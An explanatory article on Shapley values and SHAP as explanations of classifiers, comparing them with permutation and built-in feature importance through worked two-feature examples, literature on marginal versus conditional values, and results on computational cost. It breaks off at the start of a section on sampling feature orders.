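# Shapley values as explanations of black-box classifiers, and how they compare with permutation and built-in feature importance

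## Scoring the features of a classifier

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories using recorded facts about them, called features. For example, it might use age and blood test results to predict which patients will relapse. Feature importance is the common name for any number that rates how much a feature matters, and three kinds are widely used. Shapley values, which go back to a 1953 result by Lloyd Shapley in cooperative game theory, split one prediction among the features as if they were partners dividing a profit. Permutation importance is how much a classifier's performance drops when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the rows of the data. Built-in importance, which some authors call natural importance, is taken directly from the fitted model, for instance from the size of its coefficients. Most people encounter Shapley values through SHAP, a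 framework and family of software that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

### What goes in and what comes out

The data form a table with a row for each case, a column for each feature, and a further column for the label, which is 1 if the patient relapsed and 0 if not. A learning algorithm fits the model to some of the rows, the training data, and the analyst holds out others. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training rows and then do worse on new ones, so performance on the held-out rows is the more reliable measure. mlr3book's *Model Interpretation*, a chapter in the manual for a machine-learning package in R, recommends independent test rows for permutation importance because that score measures performance. The choice of rows matters less for Shapley values, which do not involve performance.

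Most classifiers first compute a probability for a new row and then convert it to a category. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, treats these steps as separate problems, like forecasting rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. By default, the library assigns label 1 when the probability exceeds 0.5. Physicians looking for tumours may want a much lower threshold, since missing a cancer is far more harmful than ordering an unnecessary follow-up test. In the guide's insurance example, the best threshold is around 0.02.

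Many models also compute internally in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). This scale is zero at a probability of one half and stretches the extremes. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while going from 98% to 99.99% adds 5.3. A feature that mostly turns near-certainty into greater certainty therefore looks large in log-odds and tiny in probability. *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a page in SHAP's documentation, makes the point that switching scales can change which features rank highest, even though it never changes which of two predictions is higher.

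Suppose a classifier has only two features, x1 and x2. Each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the other, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of all cases.

| x1 | x2 | Predicted probability | Log-odds | Label at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −2.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1 |

The average prediction is 0.45. Suppose label 1 occurs with exactly the probabilities the classifier predicts. Then no classifier built from x1 and x2 can be better than this one, although its hard labels are still wrong in one case in five because the outcome is partly chance.

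Whether x2 matters depends on which output of the model is scored, even though the model itself stays the same. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 adds 0.1 to the probability when x1 is 0 and 0.3 when x1 is 1. At a threshold of 0.5, x1 alone decides the label. At a threshold of 0.7, only the last row gets label 1, so x2 decides the label when x1 is 1. Anyone who reports that x2 is or isn't important has therefore chosen an output, even if they don't say which.

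### Black boxes, and two ways of scoring them

With four rows, a reader can see everything, but the classifiers people use on tables of data are much bigger. A random forest averages the votes of hundreds of decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the training rows. A boosted ensemble adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. A kernel machine, such as a support vector machine, scores a new row by its similarity to stored training rows. An analyst can print out every split and weight in these models, but they are usually called "black boxes" because there is too much to follow. One feature may appear in thousands of splits, with an effect that depends on the values of the others.

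*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that the boundary between interpretable models and black boxes is fuzzy. If every tree in a boosted ensemble has a single split, the model is a sum of one curve per feature, and each curve can be plotted. A regression with hundreds of coefficients, on the other hand, is hard to understand as a whole.

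Model-agnostic importance scores, such as permutation importance and Shapley values in their general form, use only the model's outputs for chosen inputs. The analyst alters some rows, runs the model on them and compares the results. Model-specific scores depend on the model's internal structure. Impurity importance, for example, adds up how much a feature's splits reduce the mixing of labels inside a forest's trees, so an analyst who switches to a support vector machine can no longer compute it.

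Scores can also be local or global. A local score, or attribution, measures one feature's contribution to one prediction. A global score gives each feature a single number for the whole model over a dataset. Analysts often turn local scores into global ones by averaging their absolute values. This average is called mean absolute SHAP when the local scores are SHAP values, and it is the most common ranking in the SHAP software's plots.

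### Three questions under one word

The "importance" of a feature can mean at least three things. It can mean how much the feature contributed to a single prediction, for example to the 0.9 given to a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 when the average is 0.45. It can mean how much the model relies on the feature across all its predictions. It can also mean how much information the feature carries about the actual label, regardless of which model has been fitted.

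Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use examples from banking and biology to show how far the last two can diverge. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model, so a feature that the model ignores is no use to them. A biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a cancer drug wants to learn about the cells, and a different model with the same accuracy would serve as well.

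Researchers tested two variants of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in features treated as unknown. The first credits only features the model uses, and the second shares credit among correlated features. On loan data, the researchers replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting from the highest-ranked, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the first variant's rankings. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and there the second variant recovered more of the 40. In a model of five-year mortality that did not include body mass index, the first variant gave body mass index zero credit, while the second gave it some because it correlates with features the model does use. Neither score is a mistake, because the two variants measure different things.

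A more accurate model would not remove the difference between scores for the model and scores for the data. Suppose a table records height in both centimetres and inches. Both columns carry the same information about the label, yet a perfect model may use only one of them. More generally, *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) proves that, under SHAP's defining rules, requiring the two kinds of score to match whenever the model predicts perfectly leaves only the degenerate case in which no set of features has any worth.

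In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) split the question about the world itself into how much information a feature carries on its own and how much it adds to the other features. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two fair coins land differently. Neither coin alone helps predict the label, but the two together predict it perfectly. A slightly noisy copy of a useful feature is the reverse case, because it is informative alone but adds nothing once the original is known. A doctor with a panel of biomarkers might want to know which ones go with the disease, or whether the clinic could drop an expensive one without losing information. Ewald and colleagues argue that no single score can give insight into both questions.

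Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, offer a good way to distinguish importance scores, which is to ask what a score of zero would mean. It could mean that the model's output never changes with the feature, that the feature and the label are statistically independent, that they are independent given all the other features, or that the best achievable predictions are no worse without the feature. It could also mean that intervening to change the feature would not change the outcome, which is a causal claim. They conclude that analysts should not substitute one method for another, or benchmark them against each other, unless a zero means the same thing in both.

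Shapley values come closer than permutation or built-in importance to explaining what moved a particular prediction. Averaged across predictions, they describe which features the model relies on. Ewald and colleagues point out that the calculation doesn't use the true labels. A feature can therefore get a large score by pushing predictions in the wrong direction.

Permutation importance uses the labels, and it also describes what the model relies on, measured by lost performance. It doesn't show how important a feature is in general. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* warns that a feature that scores low for a bad model could be very important for a good one. Built-in importance also describes the fitted model, but the measure depends on the type of model. For trees, it measures how well splits on a feature sort the training labels, so helping the trees fit noise raises a feature's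 score.

The two-feature example avoids most of these complications because its features are independent and the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Any disagreement between the scores therefore comes from their definitions.

### Agreement as evidence

SHAP rankings are now a routine part of clinical prediction papers. Chen and Huang (2026) fitted boosted trees to predict disease-free survival after breast cancer surgery and used SHAP to name the main contributors, among them endocrine therapy, tumour stage and lymph node stage. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) went further and let the attributions shape another model. They explained a forest trained on the records of Scottish patients, part of a cohort of 220,341, and used the result to drop 15 of 59 candidate features from a conventional regression for the risk of falls. (Both papers model the time until an event, a close relative of classification.)

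The use of SHAP varies across medicine. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a scoping review, 21 of the 22 studies that used a dedicated explanation method used SHAP. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney disease models, found an explanation method of any kind in only 16 of 169 studies. SHAP is the most common choice in intensive-care sepsis research, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, but researchers there mostly report a global ranking of features and seldom explain predictions for individual patients, which is what SHAP was designed to do.

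No one can look up the right feature ranking for a real dataset, so analysts often compute a second or third score and check whether it agrees with the first. In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) suggest using permutation importance and other methods alongside SHAP to "confirm robustness", though they state that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects.

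Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026), in *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction*, scored features using Shapley values, permutation importance and built-in importance. Their data covered 518 women with ovarian cancer and 518 without, and they held out a fifth for testing and trained a classifier on the rest. They argued that the model is more believable because the three rankings align. One questionnaire variable comes first in all three. Shuffling it lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, against about 2 for the next feature, so any reasonable score should pick it out.

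Further down, the lists disagree. The features in fourth and fifth place by built-in importance both have slightly negative permutation importance, meaning that accuracy rose a little after they were shuffled. Nine of the twenty features have negative scores. The test set holds 208 women, so one changed classification changes accuracy by about half a percentage point, and from sixth place down the positive permutation scores amount to fewer than two patients each. The lists may also describe different models. The SHAP values cover the whole model, which combines a boosted ensemble with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a nearest-neighbour classifier has no built-in importance. Two of the four filters that chose the twenty features were themselves built-in importances, so I would not treat the lists as independent evidence.

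Agreement between models is similarly hard to interpret. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* ranked features by SHAP for ten algorithms, found correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 between the rankings, and interpreted the leading features as "robust clinical signals". These features were the mean pain rating, the ratings at four and eight hours, and the slope of the ratings, which all derive from the same few measurements. The algorithms also learned from the same patients, so their rankings could agree partly because of something unusual about those patients.

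*Comparison of Machine Learning Classifiers for Predicting Reported Antibiotic Treatment*, a study of young children in 64 countries, compares importance scores more cautiously. The researchers computed mean absolute SHAP and held-out permutation importance for one boosted model, and stated that they did not expect identical rankings because the scores measure different aspects of a feature's contribution. They still presented the permutation scores as a robustness analysis, but did not specify how much the rankings would have to differ to count against the model.

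## How Shapley values are defined for a classifier

In 1953, Shapley studied how to divide a gain among people who produced it together. His game consists of a set of players and a value function v. For each subset S of the players, called a coalition, v(S) is the amount its members could earn without anyone else. The empty coalition earns nothing.

Suppose Ann and Bob each own a right-hand glove, Carla owns a left-hand one, and a matching pair sells for $1. The three enter a room one at a time, in random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the group's earnings. Carla adds the dollar unless she arrives first, so she averages two thirds of a dollar. Ann adds it only in the order Carla, Ann, Bob, and Bob only in the order Carla, Bob, Ann, so they each average one sixth of a dollar. These averages are the Shapley values.

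The amount that player i adds on arrival is called a marginal contribution, and the Shapley value is its weighted average over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, |S| is the size of coalition S, and the sum runs over all coalitions that don't include i. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other players.

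Other weights are possible. The Banzhaf value, for example, counts every coalition equally. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the Shapley value. If three players earn $1 only when all three work together, each gets 25 cents under the Banzhaf value, with 25 cents left over, and a third of a dollar under the Shapley value.

Shapley justified his weights with four requirements, or axioms:

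- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players earn together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games and pool the earnings, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms for every game. Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Any game is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which pays 1 if every member of a particular team is present and 0 otherwise. In a simple game, the null player axiom gives players outside the team nothing, while symmetry and efficiency split the 1 equally among its members. Additivity then determines the shares in every other game.

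### Features as players

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) applied Shapley values to classifiers of any type. They objected to methods that hide one feature at a time and observe how the prediction changes, because such methods measure a feature's effect only when all the other features are known. Suppose a classifier computes "x1 OR x2" for the input (1, 1). Hiding either feature alone leaves the prediction at 1, so both look irrelevant. But the probability of a 1 is 3/4 when neither feature is known, and it rises to 1 when either is known. The Shapley value divides this increase of 1/4 equally, giving each feature 1/8.

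In this game, the players are the feature values of the case, and the earnings are the change in the prediction. A coalition's value is the average prediction when its features keep their actual values and the others take every possible combination of values, minus the average prediction when no feature values are known. The empty coalition is therefore worth zero. Dividing each interaction equally among the features involved provably gives the exact Shapley values of this game. The method works on a classifier that is already trained, whereas an earlier version by the same researchers retrained the classifier for every coalition.

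One assumption was crude. Every combination of feature values counted as equally likely, however rare it was in the data.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the data's distribution to define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. They also showed that six existing explanation methods have the same form, a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. The six include LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences backwards through a neural network.

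Lundberg and Lee proposed three properties that such a method should have. Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's attribution doesn't fall. They concluded that only Shapley values have all three properties.

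The theorem has a gap because it omits the symmetry axiom, which Lundberg and Lee thought these properties made redundant. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. The model is the product x1·x2·x3, evaluated at (1, 1, 1) on data where a 1 is rare, and the rule for assigning credit adds the features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. The last feature added gets nearly all the credit, although the three play identical roles. This rule has all three properties but isn't the Shapley value. The theorem holds once the symmetry axiom is added back.

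### The two-feature example

The classifier from the previous section predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for the equally common inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Explaining the 0.9 starts with the value of each coalition, which is the expected prediction when only the features in that coalition are known. If no features are known, it is the overall average, 0.45. If only x1 = 1 is known, it is the average of 0.6 and 0.9, or 0.75. If only x2 = 1 is known, it is the average of 0.2 and 0.9, or 0.55. If both are known, it is 0.90.

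The two features can be added in either order. If x1 comes first, it adds 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, and if it comes after x2, it adds 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. Its attribution is the average, 0.325. For x2, the two contributions are 0.10 and 0.15, which average 0.125. The attributions sum to 0.45, the difference between this prediction (0.90) and the average prediction (0.45).

These numbers illustrate the uniqueness proof. Alone, x1 is worth 0.30 and x2 is worth 0.10. Together they are worth 0.45, so the extra 0.05 comes from the combination, and each feature gets half of it.

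| x1 | x2 | Prediction | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.275 | −0.075 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.325 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.275 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.125 |

The same feature value can get different attributions in different cases. For x1 = 1, the attribution is 0.325 when x2 is 1 and 0.275 when x2 is 0, because the effect of x1 depends on x2. A negative attribution means that the feature's value lowered the prediction.

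### What to do with the unknown features

A classifier usually can't make a prediction from only some of its features, so we have to choose how to define v(S) when the features outside S are missing. Shapley's axioms don't determine this choice, because they apply to a value function that has already been defined. Three definitions are common.

One way to define v(S) is to retrain the model on only the features in S and use its prediction. Ten features require 1,024 models, one for each subset, and the resulting Shapley values explain the learning procedure more than any one fitted model.

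Conditional and marginal Shapley values both keep the model fixed and average its predictions over possible values of the unknown features. For conditional Shapley values, the analyst draws those values from their distribution given the known features. If the known feature is a height of 190 cm, for example, the analyst draws the unknown weight from people of about that height. For marginal Shapley values, the analyst draws the unknown features from the data regardless of the known ones, so a height of 190 cm may be paired with a weight of 45 kg.

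When the features are independent, as in the example, conditional and marginal values are equal. They differ if we add a third column, x3, that is an exact copy of x1 and that the model ignores. The input to explain is now (1, 1, 1), and the prediction is still 0.9.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| x1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
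| x3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| x1, x2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| x1, x3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x2, x3 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| all three | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two rules give different values only in the two rows where x3 is known and x1 is not. Knowing x3 doesn't change the expected prediction under the marginal rule, because the model doesn't use x3. Under the conditional rule, x3 = 1 implies that x1 = 1, so the expected prediction rises to 0.75.

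Because x1 adds nothing once x3 is known, the weights for three players give x1 a conditional attribution of (1/3)(0.30) + (1/6)(0.35), or about 0.158. Its copy, x3, also gets 0.158, and x2 gets 0.133. The marginal attributions are still 0.325 for x1, 0.125 for x2 and 0 for x3. Retraining gives the conditional values here, since this classifier's probabilities are the true ones and a good model trained on x3 alone would also predict 0.75.

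The split can change the ranking even when the model stays the same. If the table held two ignored copies of x1 instead of one, the conditional attribution of x1 at this input would drop to about 0.104, and x2 would rank first with 0.1375.

The conditional result does not violate the null player axiom, because the axiom covers only players who add nothing to v, and x3 adds 0.30 to the empty coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi made the general point that the axioms hold for the value function, though readers assume they hold for the model. Raskutti and colleagues note that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the value function, and that a zero can also arise when positive and negative contributions cancel.

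### The dispute over marginal and conditional values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so they assumed that the features are independent, which turns conditional expectations into marginal ones. The definition and the software therefore gave different values whenever features were correlated, and researchers disagreed about which one needed fixing.

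Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, wanted to fix the software's assumption that features are independent. They defined v(S) as the conditional expectation of the prediction given the features in S, because this is the best guess, in squared error, for someone who knows only those features. They warned that assuming independence can give badly wrong explanations even for a linear model. They built methods to estimate the conditional distributions and reported more accurate approximations in their experiments. But they measured accuracy against the conditional Shapley values, so the experiments can't show that those are the right values to estimate.

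Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, thought the software had been correct, but only by accident. In their main example, a model outputs x1, and the data also contain an exact copy, x2. The model doesn't use x2, so its marginal attribution is 0, but its conditional attribution is plus or minus 1/4.

Janzing and colleagues' deeper argument is causal, and it separates a person's features in the world from the numbers typed into the program. Height and weight may influence each other in the world, but typing in a new height doesn't change the weight field, because each input is a separate cause of the program's output. The expected output after such an intervention is exactly the marginal average, in which the unknown inputs keep their usual joint distribution. Computing it doesn't require knowing how the features affect each other in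 the world. Janzing and colleagues feared that others would "improve" SHAP by approximating the conditional expectation better, and they named Aas and colleagues' work as an example.

Sundararajan and Najmi found a practical weakness in conditional values as well. If the analyst estimates them directly from the table's rows and the features are continuous, usually no other row shares the exact value of any known feature. Knowing one feature's value then identifies the whole row, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Counting near matches as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match. Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model of disease progression to data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten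 features, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven.

Critics of marginal values object that they rely on predictions for inputs that don't exist. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that training doesn't control how a model behaves on such inputs. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree with one another, and made outliers by flipping the first five. A detector found every outlier, but marginal values failed to rank the five flipped features highest in a quarter of cases with almost no noise and in two thirds with the most noise. Conditional values had a far lower error rate. The marginal method did worse because it mixes values from different rows, which also breaks the agreement between features and so creates more outliers.

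Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal attribution for sex was zero, while the conditional attributions barely changed. A company could use the same method to make a biased model look unbiased.

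I think the zero still correctly describes the program, which no longer responds to the sex column. It is wrong only as an answer to whether men and women are treated alike. The conditional attribution has the opposite fault. It can be large for a model that never reads the column, as Sundararajan and Najmi warn in their discussion of fairness, so an auditor can't use it to check whether the company complied with a ban on using sex as an input.

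Frye and colleagues also tested what conditional values measure. They trained a random forest to predict whether someone had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as past use of ecstasy or mushrooms. Then they trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of those forests. These values matched the conditional values of the original forest. So for a model that predicts about as well as the data allow, conditional values describe how informative each feature is about the label.

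Chen and colleagues concluded from their loan and gene examples that the choice depends on the purpose, which still seems the most sensible position. They add that the choice of model matters too. Their gene example first used the lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they switched to the elastic net, which tends to keep correlated features together, the model spread weight across those features, and marginal values then reflected the correlations better.

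*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional values need an extra model of how the features relate, while marginal values need predictions for inputs far from the training data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, based on what the model would predict if someone changed the known features in the world and the change spread to whatever depends on them. In the example with the copied column, x3 would get 0 if x1 causes x3, and 0.158 if x3 causes x1, so an analyst would have to know the direction of causation.

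Researchers disagree on whether the conditional or the marginal form of Shapley values is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal form, and calls the choice "not a settled matter". According to *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), theoretical criteria for choosing a value function have appeared only recently. When a paper reports "SHAP values" for correlated features, readers need to know which version it used.

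### Which output, and which class

The analyst also has to choose which output of the classifier to divide up. For the input (1, 1) in the two-feature example, the choice changes the attributions a good deal:

| Output explained | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.325 | 0.125 |
| Log-odds | 1.67 | 0.77 |
| Label at threshold 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Label at threshold 0.7 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

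x1 gets 2.6 times as much credit as x2 when the classifier's output is expressed as a probability, and about 2.2 times as much when it is expressed as log-odds. If the output is the hard label, x2 gets either no credit or the same credit as x1, depending on the threshold.

The probability scale can also make redundant cues look weak. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), two cues support a prediction, and removing one cuts the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

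Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often attributions differ between output scales. They simulated a million cases for a logistic regression with two independent features, one with twice the influence of the other on the log-odds. The average log-odds was 1. Attributions on the log-odds and probability scales had opposite signs in 10.7% of cases and ranked the features differently in 5.5%. Between log-odds and the hard decision, signs were opposite in 23.9% of cases and rankings differed in 10.8%.

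A feature's Shapley value can have opposite signs on the log-odds and probability scales, even though log-odds and probability always move together, because Shapley values are based on averages. Suppose a feature sits exactly at its mean. Learning its value doesn't change the expected log-odds, so its attribution on that scale is zero. But learning it removes uncertainty, and when the average log-odds is above zero, less uncertainty means a higher expected probability. The feature's attribution on the probability scale is therefore positive, and a value slightly below the mean gets opposite signs on the two scales. When Kumar and Chandran made the features vary very little, the log-odds and probability attributions agreed almost perfectly.

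Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that people use, so a bank that accepts or rejects applicants should explain the decision, and one that estimates its losses should explain the probability.

Even "log-odds" is ambiguous, because an analyst can average the log-odds over the unknown features, or average the probabilities and convert the result to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that these are different games. The difference is small in the two-feature example, where averaging the probabilities first gives 1.65 and 0.75 instead of 1.67 and 0.77.

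Štrumbelj and Kononenko usually explained the predicted class but allowed any other. Their introductory example is a Titanic passenger with a 67% predicted chance of survival, and they note that they could have explained "survival = no" instead. With two classes, switching only reverses the signs, so the 0.325 and 0.125 become −0.325 and −0.125. With three or more classes, each feature has a separate attribution for each class. On the probability scale, each feature's attributions sum to zero across the classes, because probability gained by one class has to come from the others. A feature can be decisive between two classes and irrelevant to a third, so producing a single ranking of features requires choosing how to combine the attributions across classes.

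### Compared with whom?

Every attribution is relative to the background data, the rows from which the unknown features get their values. The simplest background is a single row, often called a baseline. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that the attributions for several baselines are just the average of the attributions for each one, which makes it easy to see what the background does. For the input (1, 1):

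| Baseline | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.125 |

A feature gets no credit when its value is the same in the baseline, because there is no difference to explain. The usual values of 0.325 and 0.125 are each an average of four quite different comparisons.

A lopsided background can therefore reverse the ranking of features. Suppose x1 equals 1 in nine out of ten background rows, while x2 is still 1 in half of them, independently of x1. The average prediction is 0.69, and the attributions at (1, 1) become 0.065 for x1 and 0.145 for x2. The attribution for x1 is smaller because having x1 = 1 no longer distinguishes this case from most others. Two hospitals explaining the same patient's risk with the same model may get different top features if one uses the general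 population as the background and the other uses its own patients.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a baseline that matches the applicant on everything they can't change. Age would then get zero credit, and all the credit would go to features the applicant could change, such as education. The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the baseline and readers have to keep it in mind. Where no single baseline is an obvious choice, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over many.

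### From single predictions to a ranking

In the two-feature example, the attributions of x1 have absolute values 0.275, 0.325, 0.275 and 0.325. Their mean is 0.30, which is the mean absolute SHAP value of x1, the usual global score. For x2 the score is 0.10. Absolute values are necessary here because each feature's signed attributions average exactly zero over the four inputs.

The choice of value function affects how features rank. When the table includes x3, a copy of x1 that the classifier ignores, the marginal version gives 0.30, 0.10 and 0 for x1, x2 and x3, and the conditional version gives 0.15, 0.10 and 0.15.

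Mean absolute SHAP also loses some useful properties of the local values. At each input, the local attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. The global scores add up to 0.40, but the average size of that gap is only 0.30, because at (0, 1) and (1, 0) the two features' attributions have opposite signs and the global scores count their absolute values in full. Additivity fails too. With the same value function, a forest's local attributions are the average of its trees' attributions on the scale where the trees are averaged. But the forest's mean absolute SHAP can be smaller than the average of its trees' scores, because positive and negative attributions from different trees cancel before the absolute values are taken. Shapley's uniqueness theorem therefore supports the local values but doesn't single out this way of ranking features.

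Frye and colleagues use a different global score that keeps the signs of the attributions. For each case, they divide the model's probability for the true label among the features, then average over cases. A feature's score rises when it moves predictions towards the true label and falls when it moves them away. In the two-feature example, x1 gets 0.18 and x2 gets 0.02. These add up to about 0.205, which is the average probability of the true label (0.71) minus the average if predictions and labels were paired at random (0.505). x1 still ranks first, but it now leads by about eight to one instead of three to one, because x2 often lowers the probability of the true label.

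Mean absolute SHAP can also give the same score to a feature that has a small effect on every prediction and one that has a large effect on a few. A genetic marker that shifts the predicted risk by 0.5 for one patient in a hundred, and by nothing for the rest, scores 0.005, as does a feature that shifts every patient's risk by 0.005. SHAP's summary plots, which draw a dot for each case, would show the difference, but a table of global scores would list the two as equally important.

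## How Shapley values are estimated

The two-feature classifier has only four coalitions, so its Shapley values are easy to compute by hand. Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, so there are about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Marginal values also require running the model once per background row for every coalition. With 100 background rows, computing exact values for one prediction from a 20-feature model takes about 105 million runs.

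Computing Shapley values can be slow even with ten features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 predictions of a ten-feature credit model, using 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows for each. This required about 920 million model runs and took roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor. To save time, analysts either use a shortcut that works for one type of model or estimate the values from a sample.

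### Which models have a shortcut

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when the features are independent, Shapley values are about as hard to compute as the model's average prediction. One half of the proof is easy because the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average.

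The other half recovers the attributions from averages. Shapley's formula gives the same weight to all coalitions of the same size, so we only need the total value of the coalitions of each size. To find these totals, we pick a positive number z and change each feature's probability p of matching the case's value to (p + z)/(1 + z). With n features, the new average prediction multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ equals the total for size 0, plus z times the total for size 1, plus z² times the total for size 2, and so on. Repeating this with n + 1 different values of z gives enough equations to solve for all the totals.

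For the input (1, 1) in the two-feature example, setting z to 1 raises the probability of a 1 from 0.5 to 0.75. The average prediction becomes 0.6625. Multiplying it by four gives 2.65, the sum of the four coalition values (0.45, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.90). To score one feature, the analyst applies the method to the remaining features twice, with the scored feature fixed at one value and then at the other.

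The average prediction is easy to compute for a linear regression, a decision tree, or an ensemble that adds or averages its trees' numerical outputs. It is hard to compute for a logistic regression that outputs probabilities. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed how to choose the weights of such a model so that the number of ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums can be calculated from its average prediction. No one knows a fast way to count these splits for long lists.

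On the log-odds scale, a logistic regression is a weighted sum of its features, so each feature's marginal attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Choosing to explain log-odds or probabilities therefore affects how much computation is needed as well as the attributions. The same is true of boosted classifiers, because their log-odds are a sum of trees and their probabilities are not.

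When the features are correlated, the choice between marginal and conditional values matters too. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that conditional values are hard to compute when the distribution is simply the rows of a dataset, even for a model that returns one of its own features unchanged. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, showed that marginal values stay easy in many of the same settings. Combining the two papers gives this picture:

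| Model and output | Marginal values | Conditional values, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Fast | Hard |
| Decision tree, or ensemble with a numerical output | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that outputs a majority-vote label | Hard | Hard |
| Logistic regression that outputs a probability | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard |

Here "fast" means the time grows as a power of the problem's size, and "hard" means no such method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) found a similar split for models that are sums of one curve per feature. Of the types of explanation it analysed, SHAP was the only one whose difficulty depended on whether the model did regression or classification.

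A neural network's shape can affect how hard it is to compute exact Shapley values. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing exact marginal Shapley values for these networks takes polynomial time if the width is fixed, but it remains hard for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

These are all worst-case results about what happens as models grow. One can still enumerate the coalitions of a ten-feature model, and the results don't rule out good approximations.

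### Sampling feature orders

The Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which features can arrive, so the simplest estimate is an average over a random sample of orders. For marginal values, the steps are:

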